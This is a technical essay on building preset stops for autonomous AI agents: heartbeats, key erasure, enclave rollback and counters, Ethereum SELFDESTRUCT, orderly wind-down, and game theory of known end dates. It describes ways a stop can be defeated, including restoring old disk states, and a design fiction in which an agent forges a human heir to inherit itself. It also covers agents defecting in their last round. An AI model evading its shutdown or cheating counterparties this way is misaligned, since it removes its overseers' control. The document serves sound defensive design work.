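Anyone who can withhold the heartbeat, the regular signal that keeps the agent running, can end the agent. A dead man's switch is therefore a live stop with a delay, and it weakens the proof of the agent's independence just as a live stop does. For example, the operator of an agent that settles disputes can threaten to stop sending the heartbeat if the agent rules against his friends.

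The delay does prevent an operator from abusing the switch to block individual decisions, as long as those decisions take effect well within the timeout. With only a daily heartbeat and a three-day timeout, TEE_HEE's developers could not have blocked a tweet they disliked, because the bot would have posted 144 more before it stopped.

In other ways, silence works better than a command for putting pressure on an agent. A shutdown command can leave a record of who gave it, whereas a missed heartbeat could be explained by illness. Silence is also reversible, since the operator can miss two heartbeats after an unwelcome ruling and then send the third. An agent that can see the count of missed heartbeats has then been warned, but nobody can prove that the operator intended a warning.

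The designer can hide the number of missing heartbeats from the language model, so that only the enforcer knows it. This removes the silent warning, but the operator may still be able to make the threat in an ordinary message or a public post. It would be better to give the key to somebody with no stake in the agent's decisions, but such a person has little reason to sign a number every morning for years.

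### Heartbeats from several holders

A common way to avoid relying on one person is to give keys to n people and keep the agent running as long as at least m of them check in. The table shows three versions with five holders, each of whom independently misses 1% of daily heartbeats. The agent stops on the first day that fewer than m heartbeats arrive.

| Heartbeats needed | Holders who can end the agent by going silent | Holders who can keep it running | Chance of an accidental stop on a given day |
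|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | About 1 in 20 |

The middle version improves on a single holder because the agent can run unattended for only one day instead of three, while accidental stops are still about 280 years apart. Five people's absences are also more nearly independent than one person's absences on consecutive days, although a public holiday or a mail server failure may well affect all five.

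Collusion is harder to deal with. With n holders, the number needed to end the agent and the number needed to keep it running always add up to n + 1, so making one conspiracy harder makes the other easier. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can threaten the agent as a single operator could. Any three can also keep it running after the other two have decided that it is dangerous. Publishing the heartbeats would help outsiders notice if three holders fell silent in the same week after an unpopular ruling, but it wouldn't stop them.

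Holders can also lose their keys or their interest. If a fifth of them do so for good each year, a three-of-five agent has roughly an even chance of stopping within three years, even if nobody conspires to stop it and the agent has no fault. That is reasonable for a bot that nobody cares about any more, but bad for a fund whose depositors all still have money in it and have never heard of the holders.

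If the remaining holders can appoint replacements, the agent may last longer, but whoever controls the appointments will eventually control the switch. Instead of dropping out, a bored holder may write a script to sign automatically, since signing a random number takes no thought. Three holders with scripts can keep an agent running long after all three have forgotten about it. Sunset reviews decline into routine in a similar way, but even a routine review requires someone to attend.

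### A design fiction about dead owners

Hu and Fangting imagine what might happen to agents on a blockchain when their owners die. Their Agent Inheritance Protocol is design fiction, a made-up technical standard for Ethereum dated 20 February 2035. Nobody has adopted it, and much of the technology it relies on doesn't exist. It is useful here because they wrote it as a contest between the designers of the rules and attackers, using language models to help them play both sides.

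The standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common trust. Part of this has a precedent in ERC-7878, a 2025 proposal that lets a token's owner record a will. The executors announce the owner's death and wait for a set period before transferring the token.

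Attackers can corrupt the death registry by forging death certificates or bribing witnesses, so that a living woman's agents pass to a new owner before she finds out. They can also suppress reports of a real death, which leaves the agents running for whoever holds the dead owner's keys. The worst attack is murder, since a contract that transfers valuable agents when a particular person dies gives the beneficiary a reason to kill that person.

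The designers respond by requiring several independent witnesses, each with money at stake, and by delaying every transfer so that a supposedly dead owner can cancel it by proving they are alive. This proof is in effect a heartbeat sent during a grace period. In the last round, an agent complies with all these rules by hiring people to pass the identity checks and combining their credentials into a fictitious human heir, through which it inherits itself.

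A dead man's switch treats silence as a sign that the owner has died, while the fictional registry relies on someone to report the death. Both can mistake a living owner for a dead one or miss a real death. An owner in hospital who can't check in has the same effect as a false report, while a script, or a thief with the key, can hide a death by continuing to send heartbeats, much like a suppressed report. The registry's remedies also apply to the switch, so an agent could treat silence only as grounds for suspicion, and stop when independent witnesses confirm the death or a longer period runs out.

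Hu and Fangting considered ending the agents instead of passing them on, but rejected the idea because a blockchain has no off switch for an heir to use. That is true of an agent already running without one, but a developer can write a dead man's switch into the code before launch. The switch also removes an heir's incentive to falsely report a death or commit murder to gain a valuable agent, because the agent stops instead of being inherited. The agent's competitors and anyone who owes it money might still gain from such attacks.

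## What must be destroyed for the end to be final

When a preset stop fires, the simplest action is to halt the agent's process. That ends the loop, but most of the resources the agent used exist outside the process.

| What survives the halt | What can still happen | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Private keys | Anyone with a copy can sign payments | Erasing every copy, or moving the money out of the keys' reach |
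| Account sessions and access tokens | Whoever holds them can keep posting | The service revokes each one |
| Saved memory | Somebody restarts the agent from it | Erasing the key that decrypts it |
| Other running copies | They carry on as before | A stop in each copy, or a rule that only one copy may act |
| Hired or spawned agents, such as Spore.fun's child agents | They keep working and spending | Permissions that lapse with the parent's |
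| Open orders and signed payments | They go through later | Cancelling them while the agent still has its key |
| Contracts on a blockchain | They respond to anyone who calls them | A stop written into the contract |

The order of these steps matters because a payment the agent signed before stopping remains valid after the key has been erased. On Ethereum, each payment from an account carries a number, and the usual way to cancel a pending payment is to sign another with the same number. An agent that has already erased its key can't do this.

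### Why software cannot guarantee its own destruction

A program can delete its own files, but not a copy that somebody made beforehand. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) makes this point about programs meant to run once, on an input the user chooses, and then stop working. The user can save a copy, run the program, and then run the copy on a different input. The copy is in the same state the original was in before it ran, so nothing inside it can show that this is the second run. Encrypting the program doesn't help, because encrypted software is just as easy to copy. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) concludes that no assumption about which computations are hard is enough to prevent reuse, and that the program needs secure hardware or interaction with someone else.

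Goldwasser and colleagues chose a very simple hardware device called a one-time memory. It holds two secret keys and a single bit that starts at 0. When the user requests one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, sets it to 1 and returns that key. It refuses every later request, so the other key is lost. The researchers assume only that nobody can reset the bit and that memory the device never reads doesn't leak.

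A technique called a garbled circuit turns this device into a one-time program. The program's author rewrites the program as a network of logic gates and encrypts each gate. Every bit of the input has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and a user who has one key per bit can compute the output for that input and no other. The author puts each pair of keys in its own one-time memory, so a program that takes a four-digit PIN, which fits in 14 bits, needs 14 one-time memories. Copying the software doesn't let the user try a second input, because the unchosen keys are gone.

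A program with k sets of one-time memories can run k times. Garbling a whole language model would be far too slow, but an agent's signing key might be small enough to garble. If TEE_HEE makes 336 posts a week and signing each one takes a 256-bit input, a week's signatures need about 86,000 one-time memories. Each memory holds two 128-bit keys, so together they would store less than three megabytes. After the last signature, no copy of the agent could sign again, even if someone changed the clock. But whoever holds the device chooses the inputs, so the device would limit the number of signatures without proving that the agent wrote the messages.

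The obstacle is the hardware, which the cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *One-Time Programs* (2022), knew of nobody having built in the fourteen years since the proposal. Green's group tried to imitate it with an existing feature of phones and cloud backup services that erases a stored key after too many wrong passwords. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) used the trusted computing features of off-the-shelf devices. That works today, but it relies on a complex general-purpose processor, which Goldwasser and colleagues had wanted to avoid because such processors are harder to secure.

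Quantum states are another candidate because nobody can copy an unknown one, but schemes that use them still need further assumptions. Stambler's *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) proposes a one-time memory made of single quantum bits, but its security against an attacker with a limited quantum computer is a conjecture.

A blockchain can also replace the hardware, because the person running the program can't rewind the blockchain. In *Giving State to the Stateless*, Kaptchuk, Green and Miers mention a 2017 proposal to build one-time programs from a blockchain and cryptographic obfuscation, which hides how a program works from the person running it. The proposal needs no special device, but it needs a kind of encryption that rests on strong and largely untested assumptions. Their own design combines a blockchain with an enclave and is closer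 to something an agent could use.

### Erasing a key

If everything an agent has saved is encrypted, destroying one short key makes all of it unreadable, including copies nobody can find. In *A Revocable Backup System*, Boneh and Lipton (1996) used this to remove a file from every backup tape without touching the tapes. A 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the American standards agency NIST, notes that this can take a fraction of a second. Destroying the key may also be the only option for cloud storage, where customers can't reach the disks.

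Destroying the encryption key fails if the agent saved anything before encryption began, or if any copy of the key survives. NIST advises against relying on this method for devices with backed-up keys unless the organisation knows how and where the backups are stored. If the agent has only one copy of its key, a hardware fault that destroys that copy also ends the agent, but any spare copies must also be destroyed when the agent is shut down.

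Radia Perlman's *File System Design with Assured Delete* describes outside services that publish encryption keys with expiry dates and destroy the matching decryption keys on those dates. One key per day for thirty years comes to about 10,000 keys, which any number of customers can share. An agent could encrypt its memory with the key for its own expiry date and ask the services to decrypt it after a crash. A mathematical disguise prevents the services from reading what they decrypt. Once they destroy the decryption key on the expiry date, nobody can restart the agent from its saved memory.

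A service may lose its key too early or secretly keep it too long, so Perlman uses several services. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 5% chance of keeping its key too long. The chance that the memory outlives the agent is about 23% if any one service can decrypt it, but about 0.1% if decryption takes three. However, requiring three means that the agent loses its memory if three services lose their keys early.

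Perlman's scheme controls only what is in storage. An agent that has already decrypted its memory can keep running past the expiry date, or save an unencrypted copy, so something else has to halt it.

### Agents that forget they have expired

An enclave protects a program only while it runs. Chockler and Gotsman point out that once the power is off, somebody can replace the program's saved state with an older version (a rollback attack), and the program can't detect the change.

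An agent might hit a tripwire on Thursday, record on its encrypted disk that it has stopped, and exit. If the machine's owner then restores Wednesday's copy of the disk and restarts the enclave, the code is genuine and the disk decrypts properly, so the agent resumes work with no record of Thursday. Even if the agent erased its wallet key on Thursday, Wednesday's disk still has the key. Erasure is therefore final only if the key was kept somewhere the owner can't restore, such as with Perlman's services.

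*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that allows ten password guesses and keeps the count on disk. An attacker who crashes the program and restores an earlier copy of the disk after every few guesses can guess forever. The paper stresses that the restarted program can't distinguish this from an ordinary crash.

Rollback defeats only some preset stops. An agent with an expiry date in its code will stop again as soon as it gets the true time. Rollback erases a lifetime spending total, or the record that a tripwire has fired, if it exists only in saved memory. It doesn't change the balance of a blockchain wallet, because the owner of one machine can't roll back the chain.

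The standard remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can go up but never down. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) uses one as follows:

1. At start-up, the program compares the version number in its saved state with the counter, and exits if they differ.
2. It raises the counter by one before doing any work, so the saved version is now out of date.
3. When it shuts down normally, it saves its state with the new number, so that it can start again.

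A preset stop can use this procedure by leaving out the third step. No saved state will then match the counter, so the agent can't resume. The check also blocks a second copy started from the same disk, because the first copy has already raised the counter. A check on the software's version, by contrast, doesn't prevent two copies of that version from running at once, so *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) treats cloning separately.

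One drawback of counters is that a power cut also skips the third step, so an agent using this procedure would never recover from one. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a similar problem, in which an enclave mistakes a badly timed crash for an attack. The paper also notes that a counter normally belongs to one machine, so moving the program to another requires a trusted party's help.

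Counters can also be slow and wear out. According to *CRISP* (2024), the counters in Intel's first enclaves took 80 to 250 milliseconds per write and lasted for about 1.05 million writes. An agent that updated such a counter every second would wear it out in about twelve days, but at one update every half hour it would last about sixty years.

Other machines can replace the counter. In *ROTE* (2017), enclaves on several computers keep track of one another's state, so an attacker has to reset all of them to succeed. The system built by Chu and colleagues copies disk writes to other machines so a program can recover its latest state after an attack. It slowed most of their tests by no more than 19%, but slowed a mail server workload far more. A preset stop doesn't need to recover the latest state, because an agent that detects a rollback only has to refuse to run.

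Kaptchuk and colleagues show that storing the agent's state on a public ledger, such as a blockchain, fails because the host can show the enclave an old copy. In their solution, the enclave acts on an input only after the host has posted it to the ledger, or posted a commitment that fixes the input without revealing it. The agent's saved state includes the current step number, and the enclave proceeds only if the ledger holds exactly that many inputs for this agent.

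The owner can still restart Wednesday's agent with Wednesday's ledger, but only on Wednesday's inputs. Because the enclave derives its random numbers from those inputs, it produces the same outputs again. Any new input lengthens the ledger, and then only the latest state, which records the stop, matches the ledger. For a language model agent, the inputs would have to include every web page it reads and every reply from an outside model. Each step also has to wait for a new ledger entry, which may cost money. This is practical for a bot that posts twice an hour but not for a fast trading program.

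Some operators want rollback, for instance to undo a bad update, and *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) argues for allowing it with an audit trail. An agent with a preset stop could allow rollback only if the record of the stop is excluded from it.

### Four places to put the enforcer

No enforcer can reach everything that survives a halt, and each one depends on somebody or something.

| Enforcer | What it can end | What it can't reach | What it must trust |
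|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Its process, and the keys and sessions it knows about | Copies and restored states | The agent not to alter or avoid the check |
| Separate code in the enclave | The agent's process and its use of keys, even if the agent misbehaves | Anything outside the enclave | The chip, whoever guards the machine, and a sound clock and counter |
| A smart contract that holds the funds | Every copy's access to those funds | The process, and accounts elsewhere | The contract's code and the blockchain |
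| Suppliers of computing or credentials | The service they supply | Copies that use other suppliers, and money on a blockchain | The supplier to act when the condition is met, and not before |

The agent's own code is the weakest place to put the check, because the agent may be able to alter it, and an agent that has been tricked into misbehaving is a poor judge of whether to stop. Moving the check into separate code that controls the signing key solves this, and takes little extra work if the agent already runs in an enclave.

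A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, is the only one of the four that deals with copies automatically, because it can refuse the signatures of every copy of an agent, however many are running. *Single Use Delegatable Signatures Based on Smart Contracts* (2021) applies this idea to delegation, using a contract to ensure that a delegate can sign on someone else's behalf only once. But Hu and Rong note that nobody can modify or terminate a deployed contract unless its code allows it, so the stop has to be there from the start.

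Suppliers can end things that a contract can't, such as a social media account or a rented server. A credential that expires on a fixed date is an effective way to stop an agent that can't obtain another. But a supplier that can cut the agent off on the agreed date can usually also do so earlier, at its own discretion.

An agent that holds deposits should have its expiry date in both the contract and the enclave. For a bot that mainly posts, the account is worth more than the wallet, so the expiry date should be in its access token.

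### Ethereum's SELFDESTRUCT

Ethereum contracts used to be able to delete themselves with an instruction called SELFDESTRUCT. It sent the contract's ether, Ethereum's own currency, to a chosen address and removed the contract's code and data. But other tokens are recorded in other contracts, so any that belonged to a deleted contract stayed at its address with no code to move them. Contracts that relied on the deleted one also stopped working, which is how the owners of hundreds of Parity wallets lost access to their funds in 2017.

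Developers turned against the instruction for technical reasons. John (2022) complained in *EIP-6190*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, that its price was fixed however much data the network had to delete. Ethereum also planned to store its data in a new structure, the Verkle tree, which would scatter a contract's entries so that the network couldn't find them all to delete. Another proposal, *EIP-4760*, would have raised the price exponentially to drive users away from the instruction gradually.

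Ethereum instead adopted EIP-6780, in an upgrade that EVM Threat Models dates to March 2024. Under the new rule, set out in Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *SELFDESTRUCT only in same transaction*, the instruction sends out the contract's ether and halts the current run but leaves the code and data in place, so anyone can call the contract again. The instruction now deletes a contract only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract, so an agent meant to last a week can't rely on it for deletion.

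In the discussion thread for *EIP-6780*, one critic objected that some owners deleted contracts to install new code at the same address, and that making the old code permanent could freeze their assets. Deletion had therefore never been entirely final, since a contract could reappear at the same address.

The change applied to contracts already on the chain. If a developer had given an agent SELFDESTRUCT as its preset stop in 2023, its code would be the same today, but the stop would no longer delete anything. So if the platform's rules may change, reading an agent's code before launch can't show how it will end. Bylica (2026) proposes a further change in *EIP-8246*, under which even a contract destroyed in its first transaction would leave an account behind if it had money in it.

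A contract can stop for good without being deleted. It can store an expiry height or a closed flag and check it before every action the agent requests. Unlike a deleted contract, it can still pay the people it owes while rejecting the agent's requests.

### Winding up an agent that owes money

An abrupt end can do more harm than the agent would have done. For example, an agent might hold $10,000, owe its depositors $9,000 and a computing supplier $1,500, and have an open order to buy $3,000 of a token. If it erases its key at once, the whole $10,000 may be lost. If it sends everything to the depositors, the supplier gets nothing. An orderly shutdown would cancel the order and then pay each creditor about 95 cents on the dollar, or $8,571 to the depositors and $1,429 to the supplier.

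The safest sequence is to refuse new work, cancel orders and withdrawal permissions, settle or divide up the debts, log out of every account, and erase the keys last. But an agent stopped for misbehaving would then hold its keys until the final step, so a small separate program should take them over as soon as the stop fires. This program needs no language model, and its code can limit it to cancelling orders and paying creditors on a list that the agent can no longer edit. Like the agent, it needs a firm deadline, in case a payment gets stuck.

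Smart contracts can make much of this unnecessary. If a contract holds the deposits and lets depositors withdraw their shares after the expiry date, the agent can disappear without anyone losing their savings. For an unfinished deal, a contract can hold the buyer's payment and either release it on delivery or refund it after a deadline. A trade that fits into a single blockchain transaction needs no such protection, since it either completes or has no effect.

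Deletion is the only ending that removes the danger of a revival, but it also destroys evidence and can't be undone after a false alarm. Freezing preserves the evidence and allows the agent to be restored. In Perlman's example, a spy ship at risk of capture carries data encrypted with a key held elsewhere, and the key service can refuse to serve the captors without destroying the key. But the safety of a frozen agent depends on whoever can unfreeze it, and that person has a power over the agent that the preset stop was meant to remove.

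Handing back control, as TEE_HEE did when it released its account credentials, preserves valuable property and makes someone responsible for whatever the agent left unfinished. But it also gives the recipient a reason to stop the agent. For example, an operator who will receive the agent's funds when a dead man's switch fires can collect them by not checking in. The money should go to its owners, and the operator should get back only what is of no use to anyone else, such as an account name.

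The right ending depends on how reliable the condition is. An expiry date is rarely wrong and is known in advance, so it can lead to an orderly wind-down and then deletion. A tripwire is often wrong, so it should first freeze the agent, then delete it automatically after, say, thirty days unless an independent reviewer finds that the alarm was false. The freeze must not stop the depositors from withdrawing, or a false alarm would lock up their savings for a month.

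## How a known end date changes an agent's dealings with others

An agent that stops on schedule can leave customers, lenders and suppliers with unfinished business, so they need to know when it will stop. Attestation lets them rely on the date in the published code. If an agent expires on 30 June, a customer can refuse to pay in May for work due in July, a depositor can arrange to withdraw by the 29th, and a supplier can ask for payment in advance during the last week.

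Allen and colleagues point out that if the code is secret, attestation proves only that some program ran correctly. An auditor can inspect the code and tie the findings to its hash, which reveals nothing about the code, but customers then have to trust the auditor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The paper cites evidence that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

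Published code can show customers when a language model agent will stop, but not how it will treat them on its last day, because attestation cannot verify an agent's intent (*AI Identity*, 2026). A known end date may itself make the agent treat customers worse.

### Unravelling from the last round

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent and a customer trade once a day. Each can cooperate, by doing good work or paying in full, or defect, by cheating. They score points as follows:

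| | Customer cooperates | Customer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | Agent 0, customer 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, customer 0 | 1 each |

In a single trade, each side does better by defecting, scoring 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Repeated trade can change this, because a side that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow.

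Now suppose both sides know that the agent will expire after seven rounds. In round seven, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round six, and since nothing they do will change round seven, they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round five and so on back to round one. Each side ends up with 7 points instead of the 21 that cooperation would have earned.

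With a random end, no round is certain to be the last. Let δ be the probability, after each round, that another follows. Suppose each side cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. The expected number of rounds, including the current one, is 1/(1 − δ), so continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperation is at least as good when

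δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A random end with a mean life of seven rounds gives δ = 6/7, well above this threshold. Cooperating is then worth 21 points, compared with 11 for defecting at once. If the life is instead fixed at seven rounds, cooperation unravels. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a side that expects the other to defect still does best by defecting.

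The threshold applies to each relationship separately. If the agent has a one-in-seven chance of stopping each day, a customer who trades with it every four days has a 54% chance of another trade. For a weekly customer the chance is only 34%, too low to deter cheating unless customers warn one another.

### Doubt about the other side

The main theoretical reply is that a little doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows the end date. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) supposes that one player, here the customer, sees a small chance that the other always plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's previous move. A purely self-interested agent gains by imitating a tit-for-tat player, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it isn't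 one. The customer gains by cooperating while the imitation lasts.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the amount of doubt but not on the length of the game. Most rounds of a long enough game are therefore cooperative. With the payoffs above and a 10% chance of tit for tat, their formula rules out defection, in the equilibria that are best for the players, only while more than 63 rounds remain, so it doesn't rule out defection in any round of a seven-round game. But they stress that the formula is loose, and give an example in which defection should occur only in the last round. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

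Publishing an agent's code can remove the doubt that this argument relies on. If the code is a simple program that maximises profit, everyone can work out what it will do on the last day. If the code always plays tit for tat, the customer can safely cooperate until the last round, then gain 2 points by cheating the agent. Publishing a language model agent's code leaves much of the doubt, because nobody can work out from the code what the model will do.

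A public expiry date removes a different kind of doubt, about whether others know the date. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. A date in attested public code is about as close to common knowledge as a date can be.

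### What people do

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared random and fixed endings using 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played for money. In half the sessions, a die roll after each round determined whether the game continued, and the probability of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the same as the average lengths in the die-roll sessions. No two students played more than one game together.

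After some practice, students cooperated 38% of the time when the chance of another round was 3/4, but only 21% of the time in games of exactly four rounds. In the fixed-length games, cooperation fell from 35% in the first round to 11% in the last. In the games with a random end that reached a fourth round, cooperation in that round was still 35%.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. By the formula above, cooperation needs a continuation probability of at least 0.54 under the first set and 0.45 under the second. When the actual probability was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. The threshold matters, though most pairs above it still failed to cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave players much more practice and found that cooperation dwindled wherever it could not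 be an equilibrium. In an earlier version of the paper, they emphasise that cooperation was hard to establish even where it could be one.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on fixed endings. Students at New York University played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds and were randomly paired again for each game. Some students had payoffs with a large gain from defecting and a large loss from being cheated, while others had smaller gains and losses. The table gives their cooperation rates from the sixteenth game onwards.

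| Game | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds, harsh payoffs | 20% | 3% | 9% |
| Four rounds, mild payoffs | 45% | 4% | 21% |
| Eight rounds, harsh payoffs | 57% | 4% | 33% |
| Eight rounds, mild payoffs | 88% | 3% | 55% |

Experienced players almost never cooperated in the last round, but often did in the first. Cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience, but the change was slow. In the eight-round games with mild payoffs, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues used the players' learning patterns to simulate 1,000 games, first-round cooperation in this version stayed above 80%, while cooperation in the other three versions soon fell below 10%.

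Embrey and colleagues attribute the differences to how the value of cooperation compares with the risk of being cheated. Cooperating until cheated beats constant defection only if the other side is likely enough to do the same, and they calculate the minimum probability required. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 100% for two rounds, 9% for seven and under 2% for thirty. A fixed date may therefore do little harm when many rounds remain, but a very short life can prevent trust from forming. The earlier calculation of the best expiry date left out this drawback of short lifetimes.

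### What language models do

Backward induction assumes that each side wants only its own points, added up over its own life, and can reason back from the end. It also assumes that each side knows this about the other. A language model agent may not fit these assumptions, because its training may have made it keep promises for their own sake, or because it may ignore the date. An agent instructed to earn as much as possible before it expires fits them better.

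Competition could also favour defection without any agent reasoning about it, for instance on a platform like Spore.fun, where profit decides which agents survive. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated selection among strategies and found that cooperation could flourish for long periods but eventually died out.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, which were told how many rounds there would be. One of the games used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the tenth and last round of the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. The figures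 for the stronger models are rough, because each played only once against each of a set of fixed strategies.

Cooperation also changed greatly across successive model generations, falling from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rising from 8% to 57% among Google's models. Upgrading an agent's model may therefore substantially change how the agent behaves near its end date.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models.

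| Average number of rounds | Students, random end | Students, fixed end | Models, random end | Models, fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

The models cooperated more when the game had a random end, apparently because of how the prompt described it. When the prompt described a random end but gave no chance of a second round, they cooperated twice as often as in a game of exactly one round, even though the incentives were the same. Much of the gap came from Claude 3.5, which always cooperated when there was no chance of a second round. OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length, rarely cooperated under any condition. *CoopEval* (2026) also found that the probability of another round barely affected models' cooperation.

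Many of an agent's human customers do fit the assumptions, whatever the agent's own goals. A customer who owes money to an agent that expires tonight may not pay. Even an honest agent therefore has reason to demand payment in advance as its expiry date approaches.

### Drawing the end at random

One remedy is to publish a probability distribution instead of a date, such as a one-in-seven chance of stopping at the end of each day. Having the enclave draw once a day is safer than having it draw the whole lifetime at launch and keep it secret, because tomorrow's result doesn't exist yet and so can't leak. If the language model learned a date drawn at launch, it would know which round was its last while its customers did not, and could exploit their trust.

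The random number should come from a public source such as drand, the threshold service that signs each numbered round. If the enclave generated the number itself, the machine's owner could roll the agent back after an unlucky draw and try again. With drand, repeating the draw gives the same number, and anyone can check whether the agent should have stopped.

Some evidence suggests that hiding the end of a game from language models helps sustain cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models in a fifteen-round game could see the current round number but not the total, and they kept cooperating about 90% of the time through the last round. However, the game had a fixed end, and the models had no information about how likely it was to stop.

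A random end makes the agent harder to rely on. Under the one-in-seven rule, it has a 46% chance of surviving the next five draws, so it suits frequent small trades better than long jobs. A random end also raises the expected harm from an unnoticed failure. Harm grows with the square of the agent's lifetime, so the occasional long life adds more harm than the short ones avoid. In the earlier example, expected harm rises from about $24 for a fixed seven-day life to about $45 for a random life with the same mean.

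Strictly, the distribution can't have a maximum either, because if the code stops every agent that reaches day 60, both sides can reason back from that day. But only about one agent in 10,000 would run that long, and people rarely reasoned all the way back even from round eight, so a firm outer limit should reduce trust only slightly.

### Posting a bond

A bond lets the agent keep its expiry date public. Its backers lock money in a smart contract, which compensates any customer the agent cheats and returns the rest after the expiry date and a period for complaints. Cheating in the last round gains the agent at most 2 points, so a bond larger than 2 makes cheating unprofitable if the contract always detects it. If the contract detects only half the cheating, the bond has to exceed 4. The bond must also cover every trade open at once, or an agent with ten customers could gain up to 20 points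 by cheating them all and forfeit only a few.

Smaller trades need smaller bonds. An agent paid for each page of a report, for example, can lose or steal only one page's worth. Embrey and colleagues cite Friedman and Oprea, who concluded that unravelling is weaker when players can react quickly.

The contract has to hold the money outside the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that a user can escape a commitment built into an agent's model by shutting the agent down. The contract also needs a reliable source of facts. It can check whether a payment arrived on the blockchain, but somebody has to judge whether a report was any good, and customers may lie to collect the bond.

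A bond deters an agent only if the agent's decisions take account of money it will never spend, but the bond compensates the victims either way. Contracts can also work between language models. In *CoopEval*'s tests, one well-designed proposal was often enough to get all the agents to cooperate.

### Leaving a reputation to a successor

An agent's reputation can outlive it if a successor trades under the same name. If this week's agent cheats, customers can avoid next week's. The calculation for random endings then applies to the whole series, so cooperation is possible when the chance of another round, with this agent or the next, is at least 0.5. This works only if the agent's goals include its successor's income. Customers also need to check that the successor uses the same model, or they will be relying on the reputation of an agent that behaves differently.

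An expiry date ends very little if a successor takes over the agent's name, customers, memory and money. Anyone who can refuse to launch a successor also gains leverage over the current agent, much like someone who can threaten to stop it while it is running.

A designer can limit this by letting a successor inherit only the agent's public record of kept and broken promises, and only if the agent reached its scheduled expiry. An agent stopped by a tripwire then passes nothing on. If the series of agents also has a final date, the last agent faces the original problem again and needs a bond.

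## Whether conditions written in advance catch real failures

An expiry date or a bond in published code deals with problems that its designer foresaw. The main objection to preset stops is that agents will fail in ways nobody foresaw. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, raise it in an article about European law. Their argument has four steps:

1. A kill switch of this kind shuts an agent down when a triggering event occurs.
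2. Somebody must anticipate the event and specify it before launch.
3. Agents act on their own in situations that are new to their designers.
4. The event that ought to stop an agent will therefore often be one that nobody specified.

The article makes this argument in two sentences and doesn't estimate how often triggers would miss, but it opens with a good example. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version, at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. It also ordered live fish, a failure nobody would have written a trigger for.

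### Gaps in contracts and rules

People who write contracts have the same difficulty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the goals that designers give an AI system to an employment contract. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every event, and covering even the foreseeable ones would cost too much. Suppose a firm rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody later leaves a vase in its path. The robot would knock the vase over, but a human worker on the same terms would walk round it, because law and custom supply what the contract leaves out.

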